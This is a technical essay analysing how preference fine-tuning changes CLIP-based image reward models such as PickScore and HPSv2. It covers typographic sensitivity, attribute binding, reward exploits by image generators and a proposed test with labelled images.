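$$s(\text{image}, \text{text}) = a(\text{image}) + b(\text{text}) + c(\text{image}, \text{text})$$

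For a model with two encoders the parts have a simple form. Let $\bar u$ be the average image vector and $\bar v$ the average text vector over some large collection. Then

$$a = \alpha \, u \cdot \bar v, \qquad b = \alpha \, \bar u \cdot (v - \bar v), \qquad c = \alpha \, (u - \bar u) \cdot (v - \bar v)$$

The three parts sum to exactly $\alpha \, u \cdot v$. The part $a$ is the image's average score over all prompts, which is also how Su and colleagues define the image-only part of a reward. The part $b$ measures how far a prompt's scores lie above or below those of a typical prompt. The remaining part, $c$, measures how well this particular image fits this particular text. Binding belongs in $c$, since a red cube is right for one prompt and wrong for another.

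A preference example compares two images under one prompt, so the score gap is

$$s_1 - s_2 = (a_1 - a_2) + (c_1 - c_2)$$

The term $b$, which depends only on the prompt, appears in both scores and cancels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, proves more generally that adding any prompt-only amount to a Bradley–Terry reward model's scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Human choices therefore cannot determine $b$, however many are collected.

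In CLIP's original loss, $b$ cancels only in the half that compares images for one caption. In the half that compares captions for one image, the gap between two captions $t$ and $t'$ is

$$s(t) - s(t') = (b_t - b_{t'}) + (c_t - c_{t'})$$

Here $a$ cancels instead. Preference fine-tuning drops this half, so the model is no longer trained to pick which of two texts describes an image, the task in the cat-and-door tests of binding.

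Although $b$ gets no training signal, it is computed from the same vectors as $a$ and $c$, so it shifts whenever they do, and nothing in the loss corrects it. Suppose a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere scores 30.1 with the right prompt and 30.0 with the swapped one. If fine-tuning raises $b$ by 0.3 for the swapped prompt, the model picks the wrong prompt for this picture, but it still ranks any two images under either prompt as before. A fall in accuracy on swapped captions can therefore overstate the damage to the model's ability to rank images for a prompt, which is what it is used for. A test that compares two images for the same prompt avoids this problem.

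A score of 28 for one prompt and 26 for another is weak evidence of which image people would like more, because the difference may come from $b$. Benchmark averages avoid this problem as long as every image generator gets the same prompts.

With other ways of pairing the data, $b$ would no longer cancel. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that annotators should sometimes compare answers to different prompts, because such pairs tend to differ more in quality and are easier to judge. Training on them would change $b$, but mostly to reflect which prompts lead to good results. Su's team keep the image fixed and pair a correct description with a wrong one. They mix these examples, called CrossPairs, with ordinary preference pairs. Because $a$ cancels, a model can't get a CrossPair right by scoring how attractive the image is. It could still get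 it right through $b$ if the wrong descriptions read oddly, as "the open cat" does, so the wrong text has to be as natural as the right one.

Kirstain and colleagues tried something that looks similar but has a different effect. In one version of PickScore they used every other image in the batch as an additional wrong answer for the prompt, hoping to preserve CLIP's general abilities. With $N$ examples in the batch, the predicted probability became

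$$\hat p_i = \frac{e^{s(x, y_i)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{2} e^{s(x, y_j^k)}}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ one of its own two images and $y_j^k$ image $j$ of example $k$. All these scores use the same prompt, so $b$ still cancels. The change does force the model to keep using $c$, because a beautiful castle should lose under a prompt for a sneaker. But a castle is as easy to rule out as the unrelated captions in CLIP's own training, and ruling it out takes no knowledge of which object is red.

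This version reached 65.2% on the Pick-a-Pic test set, about five points below the final PickScore. With 500 test examples, each model's accuracy has a sampling error of about two points, so the difference is probably real. The team wanted to predict choices, so the lower accuracy was a good reason to drop the extra images. They didn't report whether the rejected version was better at matching images to prompts.

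### Learning quality without the prompt

With $b$ gone, training can lower the loss by improving $c$, so that scores better reflect which image fits the prompt, or by improving $a$, so that good-looking images score higher under every prompt. If people usually choose the sharper image, a model that has learned to reward sharpness will predict many of their choices without using the prompt.

The direction of the updates favours this second way. Each update moves the chosen image's vector towards the prompt's vector $v$, which is the average $\bar v$ plus something specific to the prompt. The average is the same in every example, so updates from thousands of unrelated prompts add up in its direction. A feature that helps images win under most prompts is reinforced by almost every batch, while whether the cube or the sphere should be red matters only under the few prompts that mention such things.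 The size of this effect depends on the length of $\bar v$, but it exists for any collection of prompts that have something in common.

People's choices contain a lot of information about how good an image looks regardless of its prompt. Wu and colleagues tested an aesthetic predictor, a small network on top of CLIP's image encoder that rates pictures from 1 to 10 without using the prompt. It predicted the choices they collected from Discord almost as well as CLIP, which uses both the image and the prompt. The package page for *HPSv3*, the successor to HPSv2, lists results for the same kind of predictor on several datasets, including HPDv2, which was used to train HPSv2.

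| Preference data | Random guessing | Aesthetic predictor, no prompt | CLIP | Fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord choices (HPS) | 26.1% | 31.4% | 32.9% | 43.5% |
| Pick-a-Pic (PickScore) | 56.8% | 56.8% | 60.8% | 70.5% |
| ImageReward's comparisons | 50% | 57.4% | 54.8% | 63.0% |
| HPDv2 (HPSv2) | 50% | 76.8% | 65.1% | 83.3% |

In the last row, a model without access to the prompt beats the original CLIP-H by almost 12 points and gets within 7 points of HPSv2. This fits the make-up of HPDv2, whose nine generators vary so much in quality that a model can often find the preferred image by recognising the better generator. The result doesn't prove that HPSv2 works this way, but most of its gain over CLIP could have come from $a$.

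On Pick-a-Pic, by contrast, the aesthetic predictor does no better than guessing. This is weaker evidence that PickScore uses the prompt than it seems, because the predictor learned from other people's ratings of other pictures, and PickScore can learn different visual preferences from its own training data. Pick-a-Pic also reports preferences that a model could learn from the images alone. Users usually preferred Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 to Stable Diffusion 2.1, and images made at a guidance scale of 9 to those made at 3. The guidance scale sets how strongly a generator follows its prompt, and higher values also make pictures more vivid. Retraining PickScore with every prompt replaced by the same blank text would show how much of its 70.5% accuracy can be reached without the prompt.

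PickScore moved towards $a$ but kept a good deal of $c$. Kirstain's team used several models to choose from 100 images per prompt. PickScore's choice had a higher aesthetic score than CLIP-H's for 68.5% of prompts, and a higher CLIP-H score than the aesthetic predictor's for 90.5%.

Wu and colleagues saw a similar shift in HPS. They plotted its scores against CLIP's for images generated from photo captions. The two rose together, but HPS gave less weight to the direct match between picture and text. They compared this to the "alignment tax" in language models, where training on human preferences improves some abilities but weakens others.

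ImageReward's learning curve may be further evidence that fine-tuning mostly teaches general quality. Its BLIP backbone started at 57.8% accuracy and reached 63.1% after training on about 1,000 prompts, then needed about 8,000 to reach 65.1%. About an eighth of the prompts therefore produced most of the gain. A model could learn general quality from so few prompts, but learning which of many possible attributes goes with which of many objects should take more. However, gains often slow down as a model gets more data, which may also explain the curve.

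### When people's choices can correct CLIP

Two invented cases, with $\alpha = 100$, show how the loss affects CLIP's weaknesses. In the first, the prompt is "a dog in a park". Image A shows a dog in a park, and image B shows an empty park with a sign that says "DOG". CLIP gives A a cosine of 0.30 and B a cosine of 0.32. The gap of 0.02 becomes 2 after scaling, so the model predicts that the user will pick B with a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. The user picks A, so the loss is 2.13 instead of the 0.13 it would have been for B. The error is 0.88, close to the maximum of 1, so training pushes the model strongly away from rewarding the sign.

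In the second case, the prompt is "a red cube and a blue sphere". Image A matches the prompt and image B swaps the colours. CLIP scores them 0.301 and 0.300, a gap of 0.001, so the predicted preference for A is only 52.5%. If the user picks A, the loss is 0.64 and the error is 0.475. The training signal is about half as strong as in the first case, but still considerable. To predict A with 88% confidence, the model would need a gap twenty times as large.

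But the training update doesn't depend on why the user picked image A. The two images differ in many ways, and the update rewards all the differences that the encoders can easily express. If A has the correct colours but is also sharper, the model can lower its loss by rewarding sharpness without changing how it scores colours. Training can separate the two explanations only if the correct image is sometimes the blurrier one and people still choose it. If users declare a tie between a correct image and an equally pretty one with the colours swapped, training even shrinks whatever small gap CLIP had between them.

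This can be made more exact. Suppose the score contains a term $w f$, where $f$ is 1 if the image contains a legible word from the prompt and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the reward for it. Averaged over the training pairs, the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \text{average of } (\hat p_1 - p_1)(f_1 - f_2)$$

If both images have such a word, or neither does, then $f_1 - f_2 = 0$ and the pair doesn't change $w$. If only one has it, the change in $w$ depends on how often people choose that image compared with the model's prediction. Suppose the model predicts 88%. If people choose the image 70% of the time, $w$ falls, even though most people still choose that image. If they choose it 88% of the time, $w$ stays the same. If they choose it 95% of the time, perhaps because many prompts asked for a sign or a book cover, $w$ rises and the weakness gets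 worse.

Where CLIP overrates a feature, fine-tuning can correct the weakness if the training pairs differ in that feature and people favour it less than CLIP does. For binding, where CLIP underrates the correct arrangement, people must choose that arrangement more often than CLIP predicts. In both cases, other differences between the images must not explain people's choices more easily. A weakness that never meets these conditions will probably survive in some form, although changes that fine-tuning makes for other reasons can still weaken or worsen it.

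The number of useful pairs matters too. If one in a thousand Pick-a-Pic comparisons paired an image of a written word with an image of the thing it names, there would be about 580 such pairs, and roughly one batch in eight would contain one. That might be enough to reduce a large error like the one with the sign. It seems much less promising for binding, where the correct choice depends on the specific objects and attributes, so one example helps little with the next.

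### What the training pairs contained

The number of such pairs depended on the prompts and the generators. Pick-a-Pic's images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5) and early variants of Stable Diffusion XL. The Discord images behind HPS also came from Stable Diffusion. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) lists attribute binding, counting, spatial relationships and text rendering among the known failings of diffusion models trained on captions from the internet. Xu and colleagues also name wrong numbers, attributes and relationships as a common problem in generated images.

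Preference fine-tuning leaves CLIP's typographic sensitivity mostly uncorrected. Generators that can't spell produce few images with a legible word from the prompt, so people rarely get the chance to reject one. HPDv2's real photographs can contain readable signs, but captions of everyday scenes probably don't often repeat the words on them.

Swapped or blended colours must be much more common in these datasets, but a pair is useful for correcting them only if exactly one image has the right colours. If a generator gets the colours right with probability $q$, independently for each image, this happens with probability $2q(1-q)$. That is 50% for a generator that succeeds half the time, but only 18% if it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time. With weak generators, both images are usually wrong, so the user chooses between them on other grounds.

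The prompts also limit what fine-tuning can change, because binding matters only when a prompt gives different attributes or roles to different things. The Pick-a-Pic paper lists ten example prompts from its dataset, including "A panda bear as a mad scientist" and "product photo of a sneakers". None of the ten gives different attributes to two objects, and only a few describe a relation that could be reversed, such as a squid towering over the Earth. The paper also lists ten COCO captions for comparison, and the first describes a man with a red helmet on a small moped. Ten hand-picked prompts can't show how common such descriptions are, but HPDv2 took many of its prompts from COCO, so it may well contain more tests of binding than Pick-a-Pic does.

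Newer data should contain more of the missing contrasts. *HPSv3* (2025) criticises HPDv2 for lacking high-quality photographs and images from the leading generators of its time, and adds images from FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3 and others for the old prompts. These generators render text and bind attributes to objects more accurately than those of 2022, so more pairs should have exactly one correct image. But the newer generator usually also makes the prettier image. A preference model can then pick the correct image by its looks, so it learns less about binding from the added pairs than their number suggests.

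Even very large collections of votes don't remove this ambiguity by themselves. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on around five million votes for images from more than 100 generators. Training included random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation so that the model would depend less on such simple properties. The paper still describes the result as a measure of overall preference that doesn't explicitly check whether an image follows its prompt, and it adds separate scores for requested and unwanted content.

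The number of useful pairs in the 2023 datasets seems to be unknown, since neither the PickScore paper nor the HPS paper reports how many images contain legible words from their prompts, or how many pairs have the right attributes in only one image. Counting the images with legible words would be fairly easy, because Pick-a-Pic has only a tiny fraction of the number of images that Lin and colleagues searched for text in LAION-2B. Finding the pairs with swapped attributes would take more work, because a person, or a model that reliably matches attributes to objects, would have to check each image against its prompt.

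## Whether PickScore and HPS still respond to words written in the picture

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether PickScore and HPS still respond to words written in the picture. One could test this by writing words on a set of images, comparing their PickScore and HPS scores before and after, and repeating the measurement with the unmodified CLIP ViT-H/14 as a control. Belouadi and colleagues came closest when they scrambled the letters in scientific figures, but they scored the figures with an encoder that had no preference training.

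The evidence below is therefore all indirect. Most of it comes from image generators trained with preference models as rewards. If such a generator starts putting more words in its images, the preference model may be the cause, but so may the prompts, the generator's existing tendencies or another reward used in the same run.

There is reason to expect that the weakness survived, because CLIP-H is clearly sensitive to written words and the preference data probably contained few pairs that would correct this. Frozen layers are less likely to have prevented a correction. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on typographic attacks against household robots, researchers have traced the sensitivity to certain attention heads in the later layers of CLIP's image encoder. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that pass information between patches of the image. HPS's training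 didn't freeze the last layers, so it could probably have changed these heads if the data had included enough of those pairs.

### Stray text after training on preferences

The most suggestive recent observation comes from *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, by a team at Arena Intelligence, which runs a public leaderboard where people vote on generated images. The team trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image generator, on a preference reward combined with two checklists. One is for checking that the image contains what the prompt requested. The other is for checking for unwanted additions, and applies only to prompts that leave little room for them. A vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, answers the checklist questions during training.

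The team ran this recipe once with PickScore as the preference reward and once with their own Arena reward model. They then examined 205 failures of the best run and found two recurring exploits. One was garbled or unrequested text, such as meaningless strings on a napkin when the prompt asked for no writing. The other was a drift towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. They don't report how many of the 205 images had each fault, or how often the original FLUX.2-dev produces stray text.

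To stop the first exploit, they had Qwen3.6-27B check every training image for garbled, misspelled or meaningless text, and for the same text repeated many times by mistake. A second detector compared the image's style with the original generator's. Let $z$ be the image's preference reward, measured in standard deviations above or below the batch average, and let $v$ be 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. The reward used in training is

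$$\bar z = z - v \max(z, 0)$$

If an image has garbled text, a preference reward of 1.5 is replaced with 0, but a reward of −0.5 is left unchanged. Images without faults get no bonus. The team call this a veto because it cancels a good preference score without giving the generator another score to maximize. Adding the detectors' results to the reward as a separate term worked much less well. With the Arena model, the win rate against the original generator was 0.526, compared with 0.635 for the veto. With PickScore, it was 0.419, compared with 0.571.

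These win rates come from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which compared the trained and original generators' images for 1,000 prompts. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a split verdict counted as half a win. GPT-5.4 judged the same images as a check. A win rate of 0.5 means training made no difference overall.

| Reward used to train FLUX.2-dev | Arena model: Gemini / GPT-5.4 | PickScore: Gemini / GPT-5.4 |
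|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 / 0.417 | 0.461 / 0.517 |
| Preference and checklists | 0.642 / 0.561 | 0.581 / 0.611 |
| Preference, checklists and vetoes | 0.635 / 0.567 | 0.571 / 0.585 |
| Average of the weights from the two runs above | 0.660 / 0.572 | 0.626 / 0.623 |

PickScore alone made the generator slightly worse according to Gemini. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate was 0.434 to 0.487. According to GPT-5.4, the win rate was slightly above 0.5, but the confidence interval included 0.5. The checklists produced most of the improvement, and the vetoes alone didn't raise the win rate.

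The vetoes seem to have improved the lettering. Clean text accounted for 9% of the wins in the run with vetoes and 3% in the run without them. But clear losses rose from 204 to 234, and only 92 prompts were losses in both runs. Averaging the two generators' weights combined some of the strengths of each. People's votes on the Arena leaderboard support the overall gain. The original generator was rated 1133, the first-stage generator 1190 and the averaged one 1202. The averaged generator's 69-point lead over the original corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons. The team trained each version only once, so small differences between runs may be due to chance.

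### The audited run probably did not use CLIP

The failures probably came from the other run, not the PickScore run, in which case these results aren't evidence about PickScore. The paper doesn't name the run it audited, so we have to infer it from the reported numbers.

Gemini gave the Arena run a win rate of 0.642, the highest of the first-stage runs. The paper also reports 204 clear losses for its best first-stage run, almost the same as the 205 audited failures. With 1,000 prompts, a win rate of 0.642 and 204 clear losses imply 488 clear wins and 308 split verdicts. These counts give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.024, which matches the reported interval of 0.617 to 0.666. The PickScore run's interval, 0.554 to 0.607, is too wide for 204 clear losses and implies about 300.

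The Arena reward model is built on Qwen3.6-27B, the same vision-language model that answered the checklist questions. If this identification is right, no part of the reward came from a CLIP model, so the stray text can't be a weakness inherited from CLIP. The PickScore run may also have produced stray text. The team applied the vetoes to that run too, but the resulting win rates don't show whether it produced any.

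Another possible explanation is that FLUX.2-dev fills signs, labels and screens with gibberish unless the prompt specifies the exact words. Before generating the test images, the team had Gemini expand each prompt using the official FLUX.2 instructions, which ask for those words for this reason. Training on the Arena model alone also pushed the generator towards generic decoration. A generator that adds more objects may add more surfaces that usually carry writing and fill them with nonsense, even if the reward doesn't favour text. The original generator received the same expanded prompts, so the expansion alone can't explain why the trained one did worse.

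The team's second generator, Ideogram 4, is known for good lettering, but training could make that lettering substantially worse. The team therefore rewarded correct spelling of the requested words in all the Ideogram runs they report. They saw no clear reward hacking in the resulting first-stage generator and didn't add vetoes. So training on preferences and checklists doesn't reliably encourage legible writing, and the effect seems to depend heavily on the generator.

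### Prompt words and gibberish

What the text says matters as much as how much of it there is. If a reward model has CLIP's typographic sensitivity and the prompt is "a cup of coffee on a wooden table", a generator can raise its score by writing "COFFEE" on the cup but gains little from writing "XQFROE" on a napkin. The scrambled figures of Belouadi and colleagues got lower CLIPScores for the same reason.

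Gibberish lettering is therefore poor evidence of CLIP's sensitivity to written words, even in a generator trained on PickScore. That sensitivity could still contribute indirectly, since a generator that spells badly might produce a half-readable version of a word from the prompt and earn part of the reward for it. Gibberish could also come from a bias learned from people's choices. If people often chose posters, packaging and other designs with lettering, a preference model could learn to reward the look of text whether or not it makes sense.

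The Arena team's text detector looks for garbled or repeated text, so it would miss the clearest sign of CLIP's flaw, which is an unrequested word from the prompt, such as "COFFEE", spelled correctly and written once in the image. That image would keep its full preference reward. The checklist for unwanted additions might catch the word, but only for prompts that call for strict adherence. An audit for CLIP's weakness would have to count the legible prompt words that appear in images when the prompt didn't ask for them to be written, and compare that count with the original generator's.

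### Lettering after training on PickScore alone

Generators trained on one reward at a time give a cleaner comparison. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) introduced a reinforcement learning method for image generators and applied it to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in separate runs. One run used PickScore as the reward, one used a text-recognition program, and one used GenEval, which uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects.

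The text-recognition reward compares the words that the program reads in an image with the words that the prompt put in quotation marks:

$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\, 0\right)$$

$N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of characters requested, and $N_e$ is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn the recognised text into the requested text. If the requested text is "OPEN" and the recognised text is "OPFN", the reward is 0.75. The average reward over 1,000 test prompts is also the measure of lettering accuracy.

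*Flow-GRPO* doesn't report lettering accuracy for the generator trained on PickScore, but two later papers measured it on the released models. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the models by length of training instead of by reward, but the scores make clear which reward each was trained on. *Flow-OPD* (2026) labels them by reward and reports nearly the same results.

| Reward used in training | Lettering accuracy: *DiffusionNFT* / *Flow-OPD* | GenEval: *DiffusionNFT* / *Flow-OPD* | PickScore, *DiffusionNFT* | HPSv2.1, *DiffusionNFT* |
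|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.63 / 0.63 | 22.34 | 0.279 |
| PickScore | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 23.50 | 0.316 |
| Text recognition | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.66 / 0.64 | 22.41 | 0.280 |
| GenEval | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 22.51 | 0.274 |

Training on PickScore improved the generator's rendering of requested text by 9 or 10 points but lowered its GenEval score by 9 to 12 points, so it didn't improve prompt following in general. One would expect this if PickScore still rewards legible words from the prompt more reliably than correct objects and positions.

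The last row weakens this interpretation. Training on GenEval improved lettering by 6 or 7 points, even though GenEval doesn't reward it. Much of the gain from PickScore may therefore be a side effect of this kind of training, perhaps because the images become cleaner and easier to read. That leaves only 2 to 4 points specific to PickScore. If scores on single prompts have a standard deviation of about 0.4, the difference between two generators has a sampling error of nearly 2 points, so an advantage of this size could be partly or entirely due to chance. The agreement between the two papers adds little evidence, because both measured the same trained models.

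Even a real advantage could have a harmless cause. The prompts in this test ask for specific words, and people should prefer images with the right words. A preference model that has learned this would improve lettering without confusing a written word with the thing it names. To demonstrate that confusion, a study would have to show that the same generators also write more prompt words into pictures that shouldn't contain any, and neither paper measured this. Neither paper trained a generator on HPS alone or on CLIP-H alone. Training on CLIP-H alone would show how much of the effect was already in the backbone.

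The table also shows that training on text recognition raised lettering accuracy by 33 points, but PickScore by only 0.07 and HPSv2.1 by 0.001. These small gains don't establish that the two preference models ignore writing, because Zheng and colleagues computed the preference scores on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts that isn't specific to lettering. If few of those prompts ask for words in the image, better spelling would have little effect on the scores.

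*TextAlign* (2026) has a similar result for a FLUX generator trained to spell better. Its lettering score rose from 0.577 to 0.608, and the share of images with exactly the right set of words rose from 16.7% to 20.4%. CLIPScore rose from 29.38 to 29.65, while PickScore stayed at 21.41. This is compatible with PickScore being less sensitive to writing than CLIP. But the improvement in spelling was small, and training may have changed other things in the images that raised CLIPScore and lowered PickScore.

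### Oversized text comes from text recognition

Generators trained with reinforcement learning sometimes produce enormous lettering that crowds out the rest of the picture. The documented cases come from text-recognition rewards, although they may look like CLIP's typographic weakness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists gigantic text overlays among the ways generators exploit such rewards.

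In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev with a text-recognition reward. In one example, an image had the right words at a steep slant. People could read them, but the recognition program could not, and it gave the image 0.50. With the Flow-GRPO method, the model reached 1.0 simply by making the letters large and straight. In another example, a prompt for a map produced a giant banner, and all the details of the map disappeared.

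Flow-GRPO training raised the measured text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.87 and then to 0.95, while the pictures got worse. Wang and colleagues asked 21 people to compare 20 sets of images from the original generator, two stages of Flow-GRPO training and their own method. For text accuracy, people declared a tie between the trained generators 83% of the time, so they mostly couldn't see the difference between 0.87 and 0.95. For overall quality, they picked the original generator's image 33% of the time and the 0.95 generator's image 8% of the time.

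Text-recognition programs can also be too lenient. *TextPecker* (2026) found that they often silently correct malformed letters or skip distorted parts they can't read with confidence, so a generator can get a high reward for letters that look wrong to people. Lettering accuracies such as the 0.68 for the PickScore-trained model may be somewhat inflated for the same reason.

A text-recognition reward gives higher scores for words that the prompt puts in quotation marks, and for letters that a program can read easily. A reward with CLIP's flaw would also give a higher score for the word "dog" when the prompt asks for a dog and no writing. Some training recipes combine both kinds of reward. *DiffusionNFT* uses PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore together with text recognition and GenEval, so we couldn't tell which reward encouraged large or frequent words in its images.

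### A test that would settle the question

Scoring the same images with different labels would avoid most of these complications and wouldn't require training a generator. The control for each preference model is the CLIP model it was fine-tuned from.

Each picture would appear in five versions. One is the original, and the other four have a label of the same size in the same place. The label is blank, or shows gibberish, an unrelated word, or a word from the prompt. The gibberish could use the letters of the prompt word in a different order, which keeps the letter shapes the same. Comparing neighbouring versions separates the possible effects:

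| Comparison | Effect it measures |
|---|---|
| Blank label against original picture | Covering part of the picture |
| Gibberish against blank label | The look of lettering, regardless of meaning |
| Unrelated word against gibberish | A readable word that doesn't match the prompt |
| Prompt word against unrelated word | A readable word that matches the prompt, which is CLIP's flaw |

To put the models on one scale, the experimenter would generate perhaps 20 unlabelled images for every prompt from different random noise, score them, and compute the standard deviation. Averaging this over prompts gives the normal spread $\sigma_m$ between candidates for model $m$. The effect of a label is then

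$$d_m = \frac{s_m(\text{labelled image}, \text{prompt}) - s_m(\text{blank-label image}, \text{prompt})}{\sigma_m}$$

As a made-up example, suppose that writing the prompt word in the picture raises the CLIP-H score by 3.0 and PickScore by 0.5, and that the scores normally have standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.0. The effect is then 2 standard deviations in CLIP-H and 0.5 in PickScore, so fine-tuning removed three quarters of it, and the rest is an inherited weakness. If written gibberish has no effect in CLIP-H but raises PickScore by half a standard deviation, PickScore acquired that bias during fine-tuning.

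Some words may simply look better on a label than others. The test can remove this effect by using each word in both roles. Take a picture of an empty park and make two copies, $x_{\text{dog}}$ with the label "dog" and $x_{\text{taxi}}$ with the label "taxi". Then score both copies for the prompts "a dog" and "a taxi":

$$\left[s(x_{\text{dog}}, \text{dog}) - s(x_{\text{taxi}}, \text{dog})\right] - \left[s(x_{\text{dog}}, \text{taxi}) - s(x_{\text{taxi}}, \text{taxi})\right]$$

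Any part of the score that depends only on the image or only on the prompt cancels out. The remainder measures how strongly the score depends on the match between the written word and the prompt.

The set should include many different words. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) put one word at a time on every image in a dataset and found that some words mislead CLIP-type models much more often than others. With only five words, a tester could mistake the peculiarities of those words for a property of the preference model. As a precedent for the number of images, *Dyslexify* (2025) added text at the bottom centre of 10,000 photographs that originally contained little writing. But if the effects on single images vary by about one standard deviation, 1,000 images would be enough to measure the average effect to within a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

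SCAM's photographs would be a convenient start, but its test has a model choose between two texts, which doesn't suit PickScore and HPS because they were trained only to compare images. They should instead score the same photograph with and without the writing, using the same text each time. Generated images are also necessary, since both models learned mainly from them.

A smaller $d_m$ after fine-tuning could mean that the model responds less to writing, or that its scores normally vary more because it now also favours attractive pictures. Either change would make a written word decide fewer comparisons between ordinary candidates. To distinguish these causes, the test should also pair a picture of a real dog and a blank label with an equally attractive picture of an empty park labelled "dog", and count how often each model scores the park higher for the prompt "a dog". A separate set of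 prompts that ask for written words would show whether any improvement comes from ignoring text altogether.

If the effect does shrink, the attention heads could show where the change happened. *Dyslexify* scores each head in CLIP's image encoder by how much of its attention goes to the region with the text, and uses these scores to find the heads responsible for typographic errors. PickScore and CLIP-H have the same layers and heads, so a researcher could compare their scores head by head. Lower scores in PickScore would suggest that its image encoder picks up less of the writing, while unchanged scores would suggest that the encoder still picks it up and that fine-tuning changed how much the writing affects later computation.

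## Whether PickScore and HPS notice swapped words and attributes

Two of the preference models have been tested directly on swapped words, though not on writing in pictures. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, ran PickScore and HPSv2 on Winoground and EqBen, two benchmarks that involve matching two similar captions to two images. (This is a different Lin from the one who led *Parrot Captions*.) None of the experiments below include the original HPS.

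### Two images, two captions, four scores

Winoground has 400 tests, each with two images and two captions. The captions in one test are "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily" and "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily". Both contain the same words, but each describes only one of the images. The model scores all four image-caption pairs. The score of image $i$ with caption $j$ is $s_{ij}$, so $s_{11}$ and $s_{22}$ are the scores of the correct pairs.

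| Measure | A test counts as passed if | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Text score | each image scores higher with its own caption: $s_{11} > s_{12}$ and $s_{22} > s_{21}$ | 25% |
| Image score | each caption scores higher with its own image: $s_{11} > s_{21}$ and $s_{22} > s_{12}$ | 25% |
| Group score | all four of these hold | 16.7% |

Random scoring would pass the group score's test one time in six, not one in sixteen, because the four comparisons share scores and so aren't independent. All four hold exactly when the two correct combinations have the two highest scores, and there are six ways to choose two scores out of four.

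The text score measures the same ability as the cat-and-door tests. The image score compares two images for one prompt, which is closer to how people use preference models. Winoground also includes counting and negation, so neither score measures binding alone.

EqBen uses the same format. Lin and colleagues used a smaller version that leaves out very dark or blurry pictures. They describe it as 280 pairs, but every EqBen score they report is a multiple of 1/140, so it probably has 140 tests with two image-caption pairs each. That makes the sampling error about four points, compared with about two on Winoground.

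### PickScore near CLIP, HPSv2 below it

| Model | Winoground: text / image / group | EqBen: text / image / group |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 25.0 / 25.0 / 16.7 | 25.0 / 25.0 / 16.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.8 / 11.5 / 7.8 | 35.0 / 35.0 / 25.0 |
| PickScore | 23.8 / 12.5 / 6.8 | 35.7 / 39.3 / 23.6 |
| HPSv2 | 11.5 / 7.8 / 4.0 | 27.9 / 26.4 / 17.1 |
| BLIP-2 | 43.3 / 21.3 / 17.5 | 48.6 / 43.6 / 35.0 |
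| ImageReward | 42.8 / 15.3 / 12.8 | 37.9 / 36.4 / 26.4 |
| VQAScore | 60.0 / 57.5 / 46.0 | 59.3 / 63.6 / 47.9 |
| People | 89.5 / 88.5 / 85.5 | not measured |

PickScore gets all four comparisons right in 27 of Winoground's 400 tests, HPSv2 in 16, and people in 342. So neither model can be relied on to tell which person in an image is happy and which is angry.

It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning made this better or worse, because the table lacks the right baseline. Its CLIP row is OpenAI's ViT-L/14, but PickScore and HPSv2 started from the ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B, which Lin's team didn't test. The four-point difference between PickScore and ViT-L/14 on the text score could come from the different backbone, fine-tuning, or chance. The comparison between BLIP-2 and ImageReward has a similar problem. Lin and colleagues list ImageReward as a fine-tuned BLIP-2, but Xu's team built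 it on the original BLIP.

PickScore and HPSv2 can still be compared with each other, since both were fine-tuned from the same ViT-H/14. Their text scores differ by 12.3 points, far more than chance would produce. Whatever ViT-H/14 scores, fine-tuning must have changed the score of at least one of them by six points or more. HPSv2's training probably lowered its score. If PickScore had improved and HPSv2 had not changed, ViT-H/14 would have to score near 11.5%, less than half the score of the smaller ViT-L/14.

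Lin and colleagues think the preference models do badly because their backbones treat captions as bags of words, and add that the preference data may contain too few prompts where the arrangement of words matters. The backbone can't explain why HPSv2 does so much worse than PickScore. A shortage of such prompts doesn't obviously explain it either, because HPSv2's data include many COCO captions and so probably contain more of these prompts than Pick-a-Pic does.

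### The same image for both captions

Some of the preference models' results are far below chance, although Lin and colleagues describe the models as performing at chance level. Random scores would give an image score of about 25% on Winoground, and HPSv2 gets 7.8%. It scores this low because it tends to choose the same image for both captions.

The split of a score into an image-only part $a$, a text-only part $b$ and a part for fit $c$ shows how this happens. A test counts towards the image score only if

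$$c_{11} - c_{21} > a_2 - a_1 \quad \text{and} \quad c_{22} - c_{12} > a_1 - a_2$$

Suppose the first image is prettier and scores 2 points higher with any caption, while the right caption adds only 0.2 points. The model then ranks the first image higher for both captions and fails the test, even though its scores depend slightly on who is angry. The text score works the same way, with $b$ in place of $a$. A model that scores one caption higher with every image picks that caption for both images.

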